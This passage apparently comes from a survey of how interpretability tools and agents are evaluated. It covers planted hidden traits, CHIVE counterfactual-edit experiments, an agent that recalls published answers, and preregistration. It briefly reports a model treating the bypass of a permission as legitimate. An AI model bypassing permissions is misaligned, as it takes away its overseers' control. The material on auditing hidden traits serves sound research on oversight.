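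As with planted secrets, finding a planted trait is good evidence only if the tool doesn't report the same trait in models without it. Szablewski and colleagues checked this by grading the outputs for each trait as if the model had one of the others, and the oracles almost never passed. Tests on planted traits still can't establish a success rate for traits that arise by accident. The measured rate depends on choices such as the format of the training data, and nobody knows which choice best imitates the way traits arise by accident.

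### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can avoid planting hidden traits by studying what ordinary models already do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method that finds odd behaviour in unaltered models and tests which part of the prompt causes it.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually claimed that the range was 2 to 9. CHIVE investigates such a case in four steps:

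1. The target model answers the same prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every answer.
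4. A judge scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced Gemma's errors from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused nearly all of the errors.

Each experiment can become a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour. If $r$ is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, the researchers label the claim as

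$$\text{true if } |r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{original}}| \ge 0.50, \qquad \text{false if } |r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{original}}| \le 0.15$$

and leave out everything in between. This gap protects the labels from chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

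so luck alone would very rarely produce a difference of 0.50. The false claims are not obviously silly, because they come from edits that Opus itself had considered worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues determine each label only from the measured change, though a language model still decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. They don't use Opus's written explanations to grade anything, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

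The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the tool conditions it can also make up to five calls to an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers don't let it edit the prompt or intervene on activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

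| What the predictor gets | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also gave Opus no gain on 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B, the other main target. The researchers had filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't recur. Putting these claims back didn't change the conclusion, and neither did allowing more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success. All four researchers had helped to build Activation Oracles, and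 three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

### Uninformative tools or readable causes

The transcript-only scores show that a good reader can answer much of the test from the text, but they may still leave room for improvement. In a version with a reasoning model, the researchers kept only the 933 claims on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure. The predictor's AUROC on these was 0.78, and the tools still didn't help. However, nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edits.

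The tools did influence Opus's predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

Sometimes the change was an improvement. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this idea at every point of the explanation and didn't mention decompiling. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would give the same answer without the surrounding code.

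In another case, Gemma requested information about the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor that used them wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The transcript-only predictor got this right because it identified where the name appeared.

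Karvonen and colleagues also searched the autoencoder's descriptions for statements connecting a cause to a behaviour. They found an explicit one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. On their own, the hints predicted the right answer somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

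The tools appear to reveal mostly what a careful reader already knows. The activations may contain the connection between cause and behaviour in a form the tools don't pick up. The connection may also depend on the model's weights, in which case reading activations would never be enough.

The test may also favour readers, because it finds causes by editing prompts, and a language model chooses the edits after reading the text. In a blind audit, the trait is usually absent from the text, so an auditor can look for any concept that doesn't belong there. That works for a secret word but not for a misleading parameter name, which appears in the text.

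In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Anthropic has used such tools to support claims about models, for example that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it regarded doing so as illegitimate, and the tools provide little evidence of that. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims of this kind as suggestive, and point out that most of these case studies don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

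Such a comparison would have made an earlier success less impressive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training data. Karvonen and colleagues asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. Neither model could have learned of the finding in training. Opus 4.1's first guess was correct in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5's in 3 of 10. People who knew the cause wrote the description, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the autoencoder's explanation could be correct but add little to what a good guesser would have suggested.

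### Training on outcomes and on explanations

CHIVE's measurements can also serve as training labels. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B ran its own, so the larger model's improvement can't come from learning a stronger investigator's ideas.

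On investigations left out of training, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. The researchers then asked the models whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answers, as Li and colleagues had done. In one set, users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. In the other, an exam question came with a suggested answer. Half of the correct responses were "yes", so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The published error rates give roughly these accuracies, in per cent:

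| Target model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam answer | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam answer | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Before training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large model almost always answered "no". After training, the large model still answered "yes" too rarely, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases.

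The models don't seem to have learned this by examining themselves. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models on a task involving hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or may take more data to appear across such varied behaviour.

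Training on the investigators' written explanations gave mixed results. The large model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at stating whether a hint had caused its answer, compared with 64 per cent for Opus 4.8. The small model didn't improve. To test other held-out behaviour, the researchers gave the explanations to separate models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones.

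All the trained models did better on a simpler measure, which checked whether an explanation mentioned a known trigger. The researchers call this evaluation "somewhat circular", because the same AI pipeline wrote both the training explanations and the answer key.

The better results with measured labels may be due to the labels themselves or to the format, which also differed between the two experiments. A yes-or-no answer is easier to learn than a full report on several possible causes. Training on reports that contain only measured results would help to separate these explanations.

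### Agents graded on published answers

Withholding an answer doesn't work if the agent has already memorised it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on parts of a network and describes what each part does. They tested it on six tasks that researchers had already analysed, and used GPT-5 to match its descriptions to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. A version that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about equally well.

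In one task, which Makelov and colleagues had also used, GPT-2 Small completed sentences about two people. When the researchers asked Claude about the task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the relevant attention heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5 also seemed to have memorised the analysis. This is a form of the shared-judge problem, because the same published work supplied the answer key and some of the agent's and the judge's prior knowledge.

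The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On other tasks, it could often guess a plausible answer even if it didn't recall the paper.

To see whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

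An agent that relied entirely on memory would do equally well at any value of $\alpha$. Accuracy barely changed at lower values but dropped sharply above 0.7, so the agent depended on the experiments. Its resistance to moderate noise could come from memory or from patterns still recognisable in the mixture.

The published answers aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

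As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues exchange the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. They treat its size as the distance between the heads, then score the agent's grouping of heads by function. The score for one head is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. On the two-names task in GPT-2 Small, the average score was 0.21 for the experts' groups, 0.03 for the agent's and −0.28 for random ones. This checks the groups against the network itself and needs no published answers. But it doesn't check the agent's descriptions of the groups, and an agent that remembered the right groups would still do well.

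### Withheld answers and preregistration

Researchers can also withhold answers within a study. In CHIVE, the language model that describes each edit for the predictor isn't given the edit's effect, so its description can't reveal the answer. Szablewski and colleagues have one model guess the trait from the tool's output and another, which is given the trait, grade the guess. To guard against memorisation, a test needs answers that weren't public when the agent was trained, such as newly planted traits or new measurements.

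Once auditors know the answer, further success is much weaker evidence. Taylor and colleagues tried extra techniques after their audit ended. Some looked promising, but the team doesn't regard these results as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

Preregistration deals with a different source of bias, the researcher's freedom to change the test after seeing results. Researchers publish a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, experiments and analysis before they begin, then follow it as closely as possible and report any changes (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). The practice began with clinical trials. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for natural language processing, where it was rarely discussed, though it was increasingly common in medicine and psychology. Major machine-learning conferences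 had by then hosted several workshops only for preregistered work, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021).

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a team can easily try many versions of an experiment and report the one that worked. The paper is responding to researchers who doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. On its proposed form, researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They can still explore if they label the work as exploration.

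In a plan for testing a lie detector, the team would fix the layer, the tokens and the test statements in advance. They would also specify a rival explanation, such as that the detector responds to how odd a sentence sounds, and the score that would count against the claim that it detects falsehood. This would prevent them from trying 40 layers and reporting only the best one. But they could still register a test in which every false statement sounds odd, which couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.
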